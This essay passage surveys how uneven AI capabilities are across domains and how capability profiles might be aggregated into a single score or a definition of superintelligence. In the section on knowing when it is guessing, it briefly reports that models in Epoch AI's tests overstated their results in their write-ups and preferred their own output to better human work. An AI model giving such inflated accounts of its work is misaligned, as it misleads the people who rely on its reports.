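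| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent that succeeds about half the time on tasks of two to four hours has a horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure. Some of this difference probably comes from who estimates the task times, since OpenAI's tasks belong to people who know the projects well. Real tasks also have vaguer instructions and depend on other people's code.

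Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap. He compares the lengths of task that agents complete 80% of the time, and estimates in METR's style are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. His benchmark figures are converted from a different index, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. But in both comparisons, AI is much better at self-contained software tasks than at the software work people actually have.

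### Judgement and originality in research

Research requires choosing good questions and recognising good ideas, as well as carrying out the work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested originality by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weak evidence of originality.

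In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two rank about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt.

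METR found something similar when it asked models to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best designs have improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

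*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement alone by giving models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. In a rerun in November, two newer models scored near 50% and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, a model that was guessing would quite often score 55% or more, so these results don't show that models have got worse. But the gap between 60% and 77% is unlikely to be due to chance.

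Producing many ideas is easier than judging them. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik et al., 2026) tested 30 versions of AI models on 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. Each model had to keep adding ideas until one made little sense or was too similar to an earlier one, and its score was the average number of ideas per question. GPT-4o scored about 10 and o3 about 25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 18, and between 31 and 35 when it could reason at length first.

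The better models were also more erratic, producing dozens of ideas for some questions and very few for others. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics but worse in the neighbouring field of nanoscience. These models are now old, and the study compares them only with each other, not with scientists. An AI judge decided whether each idea made sense, and no one had to show that it would work.

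### Knowing when it is guessing

AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures one part of metacognition. Models answer difficult factual questions and may decline if they don't know. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. The autumn figures come from two of the firm's 2026 posts, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. The earlier ones come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

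| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| *Previous generation* | |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% |
| *October and November 2026* | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Accuracy matters as well as a low rate, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Of the two older models, Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 88% of the rest, or about 40% of the whole test. Claude Opus 4.5 answered only 43% correctly, but it gave wrong answers to only about 33% of the test because it declined far more often. Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

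Google's models went from nearly always guessing to hardly ever guessing, while one of the world's most capable models still guesses more than half the time. Overconfidence therefore seems to depend heavily on how a company trains its models, and it can be avoided. These figures don't include a human baseline. People also guess, and someone taking the same test might well do worse than 4%.

Judging one's own work is a harder form of self-knowledge than declining a factual question, and models did badly at it in Epoch AI's tests. The two that tried to invent a training method overstated their results in their write-ups. On tasks from Epoch's own work, models preferred their own output to better work by people, a habit that would make even a knowledgeable researcher hard to rely on.

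### Perception, persuasion and creative writing

There is much less evidence for the domains that most people would think of first. In vision, GPT-5 got half the marks for perceiving images and none for reasoning about them, for example by mentally rotating a shape. Current models are clearly much better, though vision still accounts for most of their mistakes in Kelly and colleagues' exam. The exam's tasks are simple for people, so it can show that a model falls short of ordinary human sight but not that a model exceeds it.

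The Turing test results already show that AI can hold a conversation as convincingly as a person. In the best-known comparison of persuasiveness, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the cases where there was a difference. Without those details, it did about as well as people. The human debaters were ordinary participants with a few minutes to argue, so the study puts an old model at or above the median adult but doesn't compare it with a barrister or a diplomat.

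Creative writing has the same limitation. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, mixed poems by ten well-known poets with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Readers told them apart 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and other readers rated the AI poems higher. The human poets included Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, but the readers weren't experts, and Porter and Machery suggest that they liked the AI poems because those were easier to understand. Ratings from such readers favor accessible verse, so even a great poet might be rated below the AI.

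### Why AI is uneven

AI systems are uneven partly because training data is richer in some areas than others. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the 2025 models did best at knowledge, language and mathematics, which people have written about extensively. People rarely write down how they recognize a rotated shape, so there is less text from which a model could learn that skill.

The second cause is that some answers are easier to check than others. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works very well when a computer can judge success automatically, for example by running a program's tests or checking a formal proof. Nobody can write a similar check for whether a research direction is promising, and it may take years to find out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear speed-up in several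 measures of AI progress around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

Checkable rewards explain the contrast between mathematics and research judgement well, but they don't explain everything. OpenAI's agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Code is easier to test than most things, so something else must make that work hard, perhaps the size of the existing system or the need for speed.

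A third cause is a lack of lasting memory. A language model's weights normally stay the same after training, so it doesn't learn from its work as an employee does. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that using a long transcript as a substitute is inefficient and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 fit this explanation, since preserving its reasoning between moves raised its score by 37 points without any change to the model. This improvement also suggests that better software can fix part of the problem.

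### Gans's model

Even with perfect training, some unevenness might remain because of how any system generalises from examples. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats unevenness as a problem for users, who know how good a model is on average but not how good it is at their particular task.

He imagines all possible tasks laid out along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and has to estimate the answers in between. The true answers wander up and down at random between the points, so estimates are worse further from a known one. For a task at distance *a* from the known point on its left and *b* from the one on its right, the expected squared error is

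*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. For a gap of length *X*, it is *X*/4 in the middle and *X*/6 on average, so longer gaps have larger errors throughout.

Gans compares this to a bridge in which 2-metre spans alternate with 8-metre ones, and the long spans sag. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on long spans. Averaged over the distance walked, the span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres long. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the known points are scattered at random, the gap a user lands in is, on average, twice as long as the average gap.

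Doubling the number of supports halves every span, to 1 and 4 metres, but the person still spends 80% of the walk on the long ones. In this model, more training data makes AI more reliable everywhere but just as uneven. Someone who can see the supports is much better off, because they can use the short spans and avoid the long ones. Hallucination rates matter for this reason, since an AI system that declines to answer when its confidence is low lets users see where the gaps are.

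The model explains how a system with excellent average scores can keep surprising people. Its prediction that the shape of the unevenness never changes depends on knowledge arriving at random, but AI companies look for weak spots and train on them. The difference between benchmark results and users' experience also disappears if test makers choose tasks in the same proportions as users do.

### An experiment on a small network

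Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, built a task simple enough that we can know exactly what a network should learn. Each round, the network sees four records, each placing a weight in one of five slots. Only the total in slot 1 matters. A low total switches a hidden setting off, a high total switches it on, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The network has to predict how likely the next round's total is to be low, middling or high, which depends on the setting. To do this well, it must effectively add up the weights in slot 1 and retain information from earlier rounds, but training rewards only the prediction.

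Tsiokos then used a simple program called a probe to see which totals he could read from the network's internal state. After training, the probe recovered the slot 1 total, which the network needed, 97% to 98% of the time. Its accuracy for the other four slots fell from about 30% before training to between 5% and 10% after.

The network's average prediction error was less than one-thirtieth of the pass mark. But on sequences designed to test it, its worst predictions were off by about 0.25. The correct probabilities for "on" and "off" differ by 0.25, so in those cases the network was behaving as if the hidden setting were reversed. It also tended to misclassify totals close to the cut-offs between low, middling and high. In one set of three networks, 433 of 473 misclassifications were at or next to a cut-off.

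Some of these failures happened because the networks did not use or keep knowledge. When Tsiokos trained networks to calculate the totals and then fed the results into the prediction, misclassifications fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17. In another test, he took networks that calculated totals correctly in all 1,555 cases and trained them further on prediction alone. After one training step, three networks got only 393, 5 and 518 cases right.

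This result rules out the idea that unevenness always comes from missing data, because the networks in the matched comparisons saw identical data and still differed. But each network had only about 40,000 parameters, far fewer than language models have, and did one artificial task. Tsiokos says that researchers still have to test whether larger systems behave the same way.

### Are the gaps closing?

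Nearly every gap that someone has measured twice has narrowed. Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in less than a year, Google's models mostly stopped guessing, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on tasks lasting a few hours between March and October.

Progress at the frontier can hide how uneven other models still are. ARC Prize reports that Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% on the first ARC-AGI test, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model Anthropic released in October, scored 89% on the first and 2.82% on the third. The claim that AI can now learn unfamiliar games, which the third test measures, is true only of a few expensive systems.

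A weak domain can also improve while falling further behind a strong one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between early 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If it is right, and progress in judgement hasn't sped up as much, AI is becoming more uneven.

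It's hard to measure how uneven AI systems are, because domains don't share a common scale. Nobody can say, for example, whether going from 0.5% to 100% on a set of games is more progress than going from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it at designing tests. Time horizons come closest to a common scale. METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, from different starting levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If one domain's horizon is 1,000 times shorter than another's, it is about ten doublings behind, or three years at 3.6 months per doubling. The delay would be much longer if weak domains improve more slowly, which they might because their answers may be harder to check.

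### Real gaps and missing tests

A low score is evidence of a real gap only if people do better on the same task under similar conditions. The best evidence of such a gap is in research judgement, where Epoch AI, METR and TASTE used different tasks and all found that models did worse than people. But all three concern AI research, and their human baselines are small groups of specialists. A model could be worse than an expert at choosing research projects and still be better than almost everyone else.

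Long-term memory was a gap in 2025, when an ordinary adult could recall yesterday's conversation better than GPT-5. It is unclear how much of that gap remains, because there is no newer score. Tests of social skills and the arts have a ceiling effect when they rely on ordinary debaters and casual readers of poetry, who can't show how AI compares with the best negotiators and writers.

A perfect score, such as GPT-5's for theory of mind, can also mislead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats as an open question whether a test adapted from human psychology measures the same thing in a machine as in a person, and the test's long record with people can't settle that question.

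For these reasons, nobody can yet draw a full capability profile of a current system with human baselines in every domain. DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* illustrates its ten-faculty profiles with three hypothetical systems.

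## Can an uneven profile be reduced to one number?

Even a complete capability profile would not settle whether a system is superintelligent. Forecasters would prefer a single score because they could extrapolate it, and lawmakers because they could set a threshold on it. An aggregation rule is a formula that turns a profile into one score or a yes-or-no verdict. The case for using such a rule is strongest if different abilities rise and fall together.

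### The general factor in people

People's scores on very different mental tests are positively correlated. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this in 1904 and proposed a single general factor (*g*) to explain it. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human tests at 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor's share of the variation at 40% to 50%. The two figures are similar because, if every test correlates at 0.7 with the factor, any two tests correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the factor also accounts for 49% of the variation in each test.

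For people, g is a useful summary. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that it predicts education, job performance and health. Versions of g calculated from different sets of tests also correlate above 0.95, so the choice of tests hardly matters.

Psychologists still disagree about why scores on different mental tests correlate. Spearman suggested that a "mental energy" powers all kinds of thinking. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that the same correlations could appear without it. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent processes, and each test uses a random 50 of them. Two tests then share 25 processes on average, which gives a correlation of 25/50 = 0.5. That is about what psychologists find, yet none of the 100 processes is general. A third theory is that abilities help each other develop, as when reading builds vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading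 easier.

Anything that raised g would improve every kind of thinking if g is a real capacity, as Spearman thought. But if Thomson was right that g is an average, it would stop being informative in a mind whose processes were put together differently.

### The general factor in AI models

AI models' scores are even more closely correlated than people's. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 models that developers had shared on the website Hugging Face by March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The average correlation between these models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics was 0.73.

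AI test scores correlate more strongly than people's partly because some AI tests have thousands of questions and models don't get tired, so there is less random error to weaken the correlations. But the average correlation was still 0.63 among the tests with 52 questions or fewer. The AI tests were also rather alike, since none measured spatial ability. Human verbal tests alone correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, so comparing the AI tests with those closes some of the remaining gap.

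Other researchers have found anything from a weak general factor to an overwhelming one:

| Who took the tests | Tests | Share of variation on one factor or component |
|---|---|---|
| People, typical studies | varied mental tests | 40–50% |
| 591 models (Ilić and Gignac) | 12 | 65.6% |
| 156 models (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*) | 10 popular benchmarks | 75% |
| 54 models (*CogBattery*) | a more varied set of cognitive tasks | 39% |
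| 19 models (Krakauer) | 5 popular benchmarks | 90% |

The share seems to depend on how varied the tests are and on which models are tested. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations, as does mixing large and small models.

Krakauer tried to reduce this problem by analysing each period separately, using four benchmarks. One component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that models trained to reason at length had begun to specialise. This is plausible, but four models are too few to show it, because one component would usually explain more than half of the variation even if the benchmark scores were unrelated.

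A general factor also does not show that any model's profile is even. If three models scored 60, 75 and 90 in mathematics and 10, 15 and 20 in vision, a single factor would explain all of the variation between them, even though each model scored much lower in vision. Someone deciding whether a particular model is superintelligent needs to know how its own scores differ across domains.

### Stitching benchmarks together

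The most widely used single score for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which it calls "stitching". A single test can't rank every model, because two weak models may both score zero on a hard test and two strong ones may both get full marks on an easy test. But if enough models take overlapping sets of tests, stitching can estimate the difficulty of every test and the capability of every model together. Schools could use the same method to compare two pupils who sat different exams, if other pupils had sat both.

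The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When *C* equals *D*, the model should score 50%. Ho and colleagues' estimates of *C* were 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an *α* of 2, the formula predicts 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

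They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. The capability estimates also explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. So one number can summarize much of how AI models compare with each other.

Like IQ, the scale has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of an old benchmark called WinoGrande, but they could have shifted or stretched all the numbers without changing any predictions. Epoch AI calls a value on its index "an abstract number" and provides curves that convert it into expected benchmark scores.

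The formula also implies that a test-taker with a higher *C* than another has a higher predicted score on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues accept that ability isn't really one number, and they found exceptions even among AI models. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

The exceptions are much larger when people are included. In 2026, models that could answer over a third of Humanity's Last Exam, far more than any one person could, scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the games came out. An ordinary adult's *C* is therefore lower than the models' if estimated from the exam, but higher if estimated from the games. No position for the adult on the scale fits both results, so the index can't show when AI passes people.

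### "Claudiness"

The pattern in the variation that a single number leaves unexplained may show why that number works. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed models with at least eight scores on benchmarks from 2023 onwards. The main component explained about half of the variation. A smaller second component, which was only borderline significant, gave positive weight to tasks in which a model acts as an agent and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude.

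Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the main component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, and developers can only raise or lower it. In a "contingent" world, many abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Either world could produce the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and this did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

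In a deep world, a very high score on tested domains would be good evidence about performance in untested ones, including domains such as negotiation that have hardly any good tests. In a contingent world, the score would mostly reflect what developers had chosen to work on.

### The Legg–Hutter formula

A statistical factor depends on which tests people happen to have written. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a score that covers every possible test. Both are also among Genewein and colleagues, who treat machine intelligence as a single continuum. An agent's score is

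Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

added up over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

- **π** is the agent, which could be a person or a machine.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate.
- ***V*(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
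- ***K*(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
- **Υ(π)**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

Every extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most. Imagine that only two environments exist, a simple game with a 3-bit program and a complicated one with a 5-bit program:

| Environment | Weight | Agent X's reward | Agent Y's reward |
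|---|---|---|---|
| Simple game (3 bits) | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Complicated game (5 bits) | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0 |

Agent X scores 0.4/8 + 1/32 = 0.081, and Agent Y scores 0.8/8 = 0.1. Y therefore ranks as more intelligent, although X plays the complicated game perfectly and Y scores zero on it.

Nobody can calculate the real score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can find the shortest program for each. Proving that a program is the shortest requires showing that every shorter program fails to do the same job. Some of those programs run for a very long time, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always determine whether a program will ever stop.

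AIXI, an agent Hutter had devised earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so it can't be built. Genewein and colleagues call this theoretical endpoint of the continuum Universal AI, but it doesn't show where people or current systems fall on the continuum.

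Using the formula still involves choosing weights, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. If a different language described the complicated game in 3 bits and the simple one in 5, X would score 0.138 and Y only 0.025, reversing their ranking. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, which limits how much program lengths can differ between languages. But real translation programs are much longer than the two-bit difference that reversed the ranking here.

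### Is every weighting arbitrary?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that this problem affects every possible score. They treat intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in environments, and as more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are vast numbers of both, and no correct way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count.

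Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if someone made a taxonomy of tasks, assigned weights, measured a system and calculated that its intelligence is 3.56, someone else could always construct an equally reasonable measure and get a quite different number. The same objection would apply to a more elaborate formula that heavily penalises weaknesses. They conclude that researchers should stop arranging systems on a line from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence.

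They also doubt that general intelligence is one thing even in people. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to group that ability with solving word puzzles. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of human thinking, but including it means deciding how much weight to give it relative to word puzzles. The human general factor partly answers this doubt, since it shows that many abilities correlate in people. But it isn't much help with machines, whose abilities needn't correlate in the same way.

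A weighted score can still be useful for a particular purpose. A consumer price index combines things that have no natural exchange rate, such as bread and haircuts, by weighting them according to what households buy. An employer could similarly weight an AI's abilities by how much staff time each one takes up. That score would be informative for that employer, but a hospital and a games studio would need different ones. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this kind of score, since they say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. They object to a score meant to hold for every purpose.

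### When one system leads everywhere

The argument is much weaker when one system is better than another in every domain, because any average with positive weights then ranks the better system first. The domains also don't need a common unit, because each comparison is within a single domain.

In Hendrycks and colleagues' scores for ten abilities, GPT-5 beat GPT-4 on seven and tied on the other three, so no sensible weighting could make GPT-4 the more capable model. The weights affect only the size of GPT-5's lead. If long-term memory storage, on which both models scored zero, had nearly all the weight, the lead would almost disappear.

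Yudkowsky's definition of superintelligence requires a lead over humans in every domain, and Bostrom's requires one in virtually all. A system that met either definition would score higher than humans under almost any weighting of the domains, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument doesn't show that superintelligence is a confused idea. Their argument applies to systems that meet neither definition because they are ahead of humans in some domains and behind in others.

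Supporters of a weighted average could answer that the list of domains is arbitrary too, and that a longer list makes a system less likely to lead in every domain. If a system had a 95% chance of leading in each domain, independently of the others, it would have about a 60% chance of leading in all of ten domains, but less than a 2% chance of leading in all of 80. Each domain score is also an average across narrower skills, which have to be weighted too.

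This answer is fair, but it matters less as the lead grows. Suppose a system is 6 standard deviations better than the average person at 95 tasks and 1 standard deviation worse at five. The five tasks would need more than 86% of the total weight before the average person scored higher overall. Someone could choose those weights, but they would be hard to defend as equally plausible.

### Two systems, six domains

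Mixed profiles are where the choice of aggregation rule has the most effect. The two imaginary systems below have scores in standard deviations above or below the average person:

| Domain | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6 | +2 |
| Reasoning | +6 | +2 |
| Knowledge | +6 | +2 |
| Communication | +6 | +2 |
| Social understanding | −1 | +2 |
| Metacognition | −1 | +2 |

If scores follow a normal curve, only about one person in a billion is more than 6 standard deviations above average. About one in 44 is more than 2 above, so System B resembles someone who is very good at everything. In its two weak domains, System A is worse than about five people in six.

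Seven simple rules disagree about which system is better:

| Aggregation rule | System A | System B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.67 | 2 | A |
| Median | 6 | 2 | A |
| Best domain | 6 | 2 | A |
| Weakest domain (minimum) | −1 | 2 | B |
| Domains above the average person | 4 | 6 | B |
| Domains at least 3 standard deviations above | 4 | 0 | A |
| Mean percentile | 72 | 98 | B |

The ranking by mean is fairly robust to changes in the weights. A's two weak domains make up a third of the list, and B would score a higher mean than A only if those two domains counted for more than 57% of the total weight.

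The mean is much less robust to a change of units. Moving from 2 to 6 standard deviations above average is an enormous improvement, but it adds only about 2 percentile points, because percentiles stop at 100. A's great strengths therefore add little to its mean percentile, while its weaknesses still lower it substantially. So A has the higher mean when scores are in standard deviations, but B does when they are in percentiles.

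The number of wins also depends on the opponent. B beats the average person in six domains and A in four, but when the two systems are compared directly, A wins four domains and B wins two.

The right rule depends on how a task combines abilities. Suppose A succeeds 99.9% of the time at any step that uses one of its strong domains and 50% at any step that uses a weak one, while B succeeds 90% of the time at every step. On a task with four steps, one for each of A's strong domains, A succeeds 99.6% of the time and B 66%. If the task also has one step for each of A's two weak domains, A's success rate falls to 25% and B's to 53%. A mean is reasonable when strengths can make up for weaknesses, for example because users can choose which tasks to give the system, and a minimum is reasonable when one failure ruins the whole job. Real work includes both kinds of task, so no single rule is right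 for all of it.

Neither system is superintelligent by Bostrom's 2014 definition, whichever rule is used, because A's lead doesn't extend to virtually all domains and B isn't greatly ahead in any. Ranking higher under a rule therefore doesn't show that a system meets the definition.

### GPT-5's ten scores

The same disagreement appears with real scores. Hendrycks and colleagues' total is equivalent to the arithmetic mean of the ten scores. The geometric mean is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero. GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero because it scored zero for long-term memory storage.

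| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 57% |
| Median | 25% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Weakest ability | 0% | 0% |
| Abilities with full marks | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead, because a system could score 90% overall but zero on memory storage, a form of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part, and recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total. An arithmetic mean fits that comparison badly, since a missing part lowers it by only a tenth.

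The geometric mean has the opposite fault. It shows no improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although GPT-5 was much better at mathematics, vision and hearing. The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5 had scored even 1% for memory storage, its geometric mean would have been 39%.

### A coherence score

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* looks for a compromise between these rules. Its author, Fares Fourati, uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the average is

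((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*).

The generalized mean is the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. When *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes uneven scores more, and as *p* approaches −∞ it approaches the lowest score. For a system that scores 90% in one domain and 10% in another, these four values are 50%, 30%, 18% and 10%. A system that scores the same in every domain gets the same result from all four.

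Fourati calculates the average for every *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the mean height of the resulting curve. GPT-5 gets 24% on this "coherence" score and GPT-4 gets 7%. Unlike the geometric mean alone, the score shows progress while still penalizing an uneven profile.

GPT-5's exact geometric mean deserves little trust because it depends on the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for zeros to avoid multiplying by zero. The mean is 16% when that number is one-millionth of full marks, but it would be about 31% with one-thousandth and about 8% with one-billionth. No experiment could show which number is right, and the coherence score has the same problem.

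The single score also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 could transcribe speech but scored zero for rhythm, so its hearing score falls from 60% to almost zero when Fourati uses a geometric mean within hearing. Any profile will contain a zero if someone divides it finely enough.

Fourati defends the measure by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 57% to its results on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, where versions of it scored about 10% and 18%. That isn't good evidence, because percentages on different tests have no reason to match. Entrants in the 2026 ARC Prize later exceeded 85% on the private version of that benchmark, which doesn't mean that their programs had balanced abilities. The better reason to use the measure is that a steep fall in its curve as *p* decreases indicates a serious weakness that an average obscures.

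### Why a scale that stops at human level fails

These percentages also cannot show superhuman ability, because full marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale only mean human level. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so the AI agents that constructed the Navier–Stokes proof in 2026 could not score higher.

If 100% meant matching the average person, System B would score 100% in all six domains, and so would a system 50 standard deviations above average in every one. A scale with that cap can't distinguish a machine that resembles a gifted person from a superintelligence under any aggregation rule.

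Removing the cap would let one very high score offset weakness in every other domain. A pocket calculator that scored +100 in arithmetic and −5 in each of five other domains would have a mean of 12.5, more than three times System A's. A mean therefore needs the cap to measure breadth, even though the cap prevents it from measuring superiority.

### Margin and coverage

A better approach keeps the two requirements separate. A margin sets how far ahead a system must be within a domain, and coverage sets the share of domains in which it must reach that margin. A larger lead in one domain then can't make up for failure in another.

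Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a single index for AI systems. The name refers to Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by energy use. The index combines scores on ten qualities, including planning, memory and cost-effectiveness, using a weighted geometric mean. Each score is capped at 1, so the index has a ceiling. For superintelligence, he adds a direct comparison with teams of human experts on families of related tasks.

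For each family, the margin is the system's average lead over the experts divided by the standard error of that lead. The standard error measures how much that lead could vary by chance, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. Chojecki suggests a minimum margin of 2 and requires coverage of at least 95%.

Dividing by the standard error tests how certain the lead is instead of how large it is. Suppose a system beats the experts by one percentage point on average, and the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 10/√100 = 1 point, so the margin is 1 and the system fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error is half a point, so the margin is 2 and the system passes, although its lead is still only one point. Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" requires a large lead. An evaluator could measure the lead's size by dividing it by the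 spread of ability among people, and then use the standard error to check that the lead is real.

The coverage rule is also stricter than it looks. Chojecki requires 95% coverage and the minimum margin in every family, but the second requirement amounts to 100% coverage. He acknowledges this and says he keeps the 95% figure as a reminder. A system must also meet conditions on cost, innovation and self-improvement, so a machine that outperformed expert teams at everything but never improved itself would not be superintelligent. This definition is narrower than Bostrom's, which concerns what a system can do and not how it develops.

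Without the extra conditions, margin and coverage work well on the two imaginary systems. If the margin is 3 standard deviations of human ability, A has 67% coverage and B has none, so both fall short of the required 95%. If the margin is 1 standard deviation, B passes with 100% and A still fails. Evaluators could instead report coverage at several margins, which would show both the breadth and size of a system's lead.

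This still requires a list of domains, and its length affects how strict the 95% threshold is. On a list of ten, a system has to pass every domain, because failing one leaves it at 90%. On a list of 80, it can fail four. The rule also treats all failures alike, whether the system is bad at judging musical rhythm or at noticing its own mistakes.

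## Can a system with weak spots be superintelligent?

A rule such as 95% coverage allows a system to fail somewhere but leaves open which failures matter. Some writers on AI insist on breadth, while others think enough great strengths can make up for the gaps. Some would drop the word "superintelligence" altogether, and some think breadth is the wrong goal.

### The case for insisting on breadth

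Anyone who relaxes the breadth requirement still has to explain why outperforming humans at one task isn't enough for superintelligence. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom points out that bats interpret sonar better than people do, and calculators are better at arithmetic. He expected software to outperform people at a growing number of specific tasks, but argued that some profound issues arise only when machines can "substitute for humans across the board".

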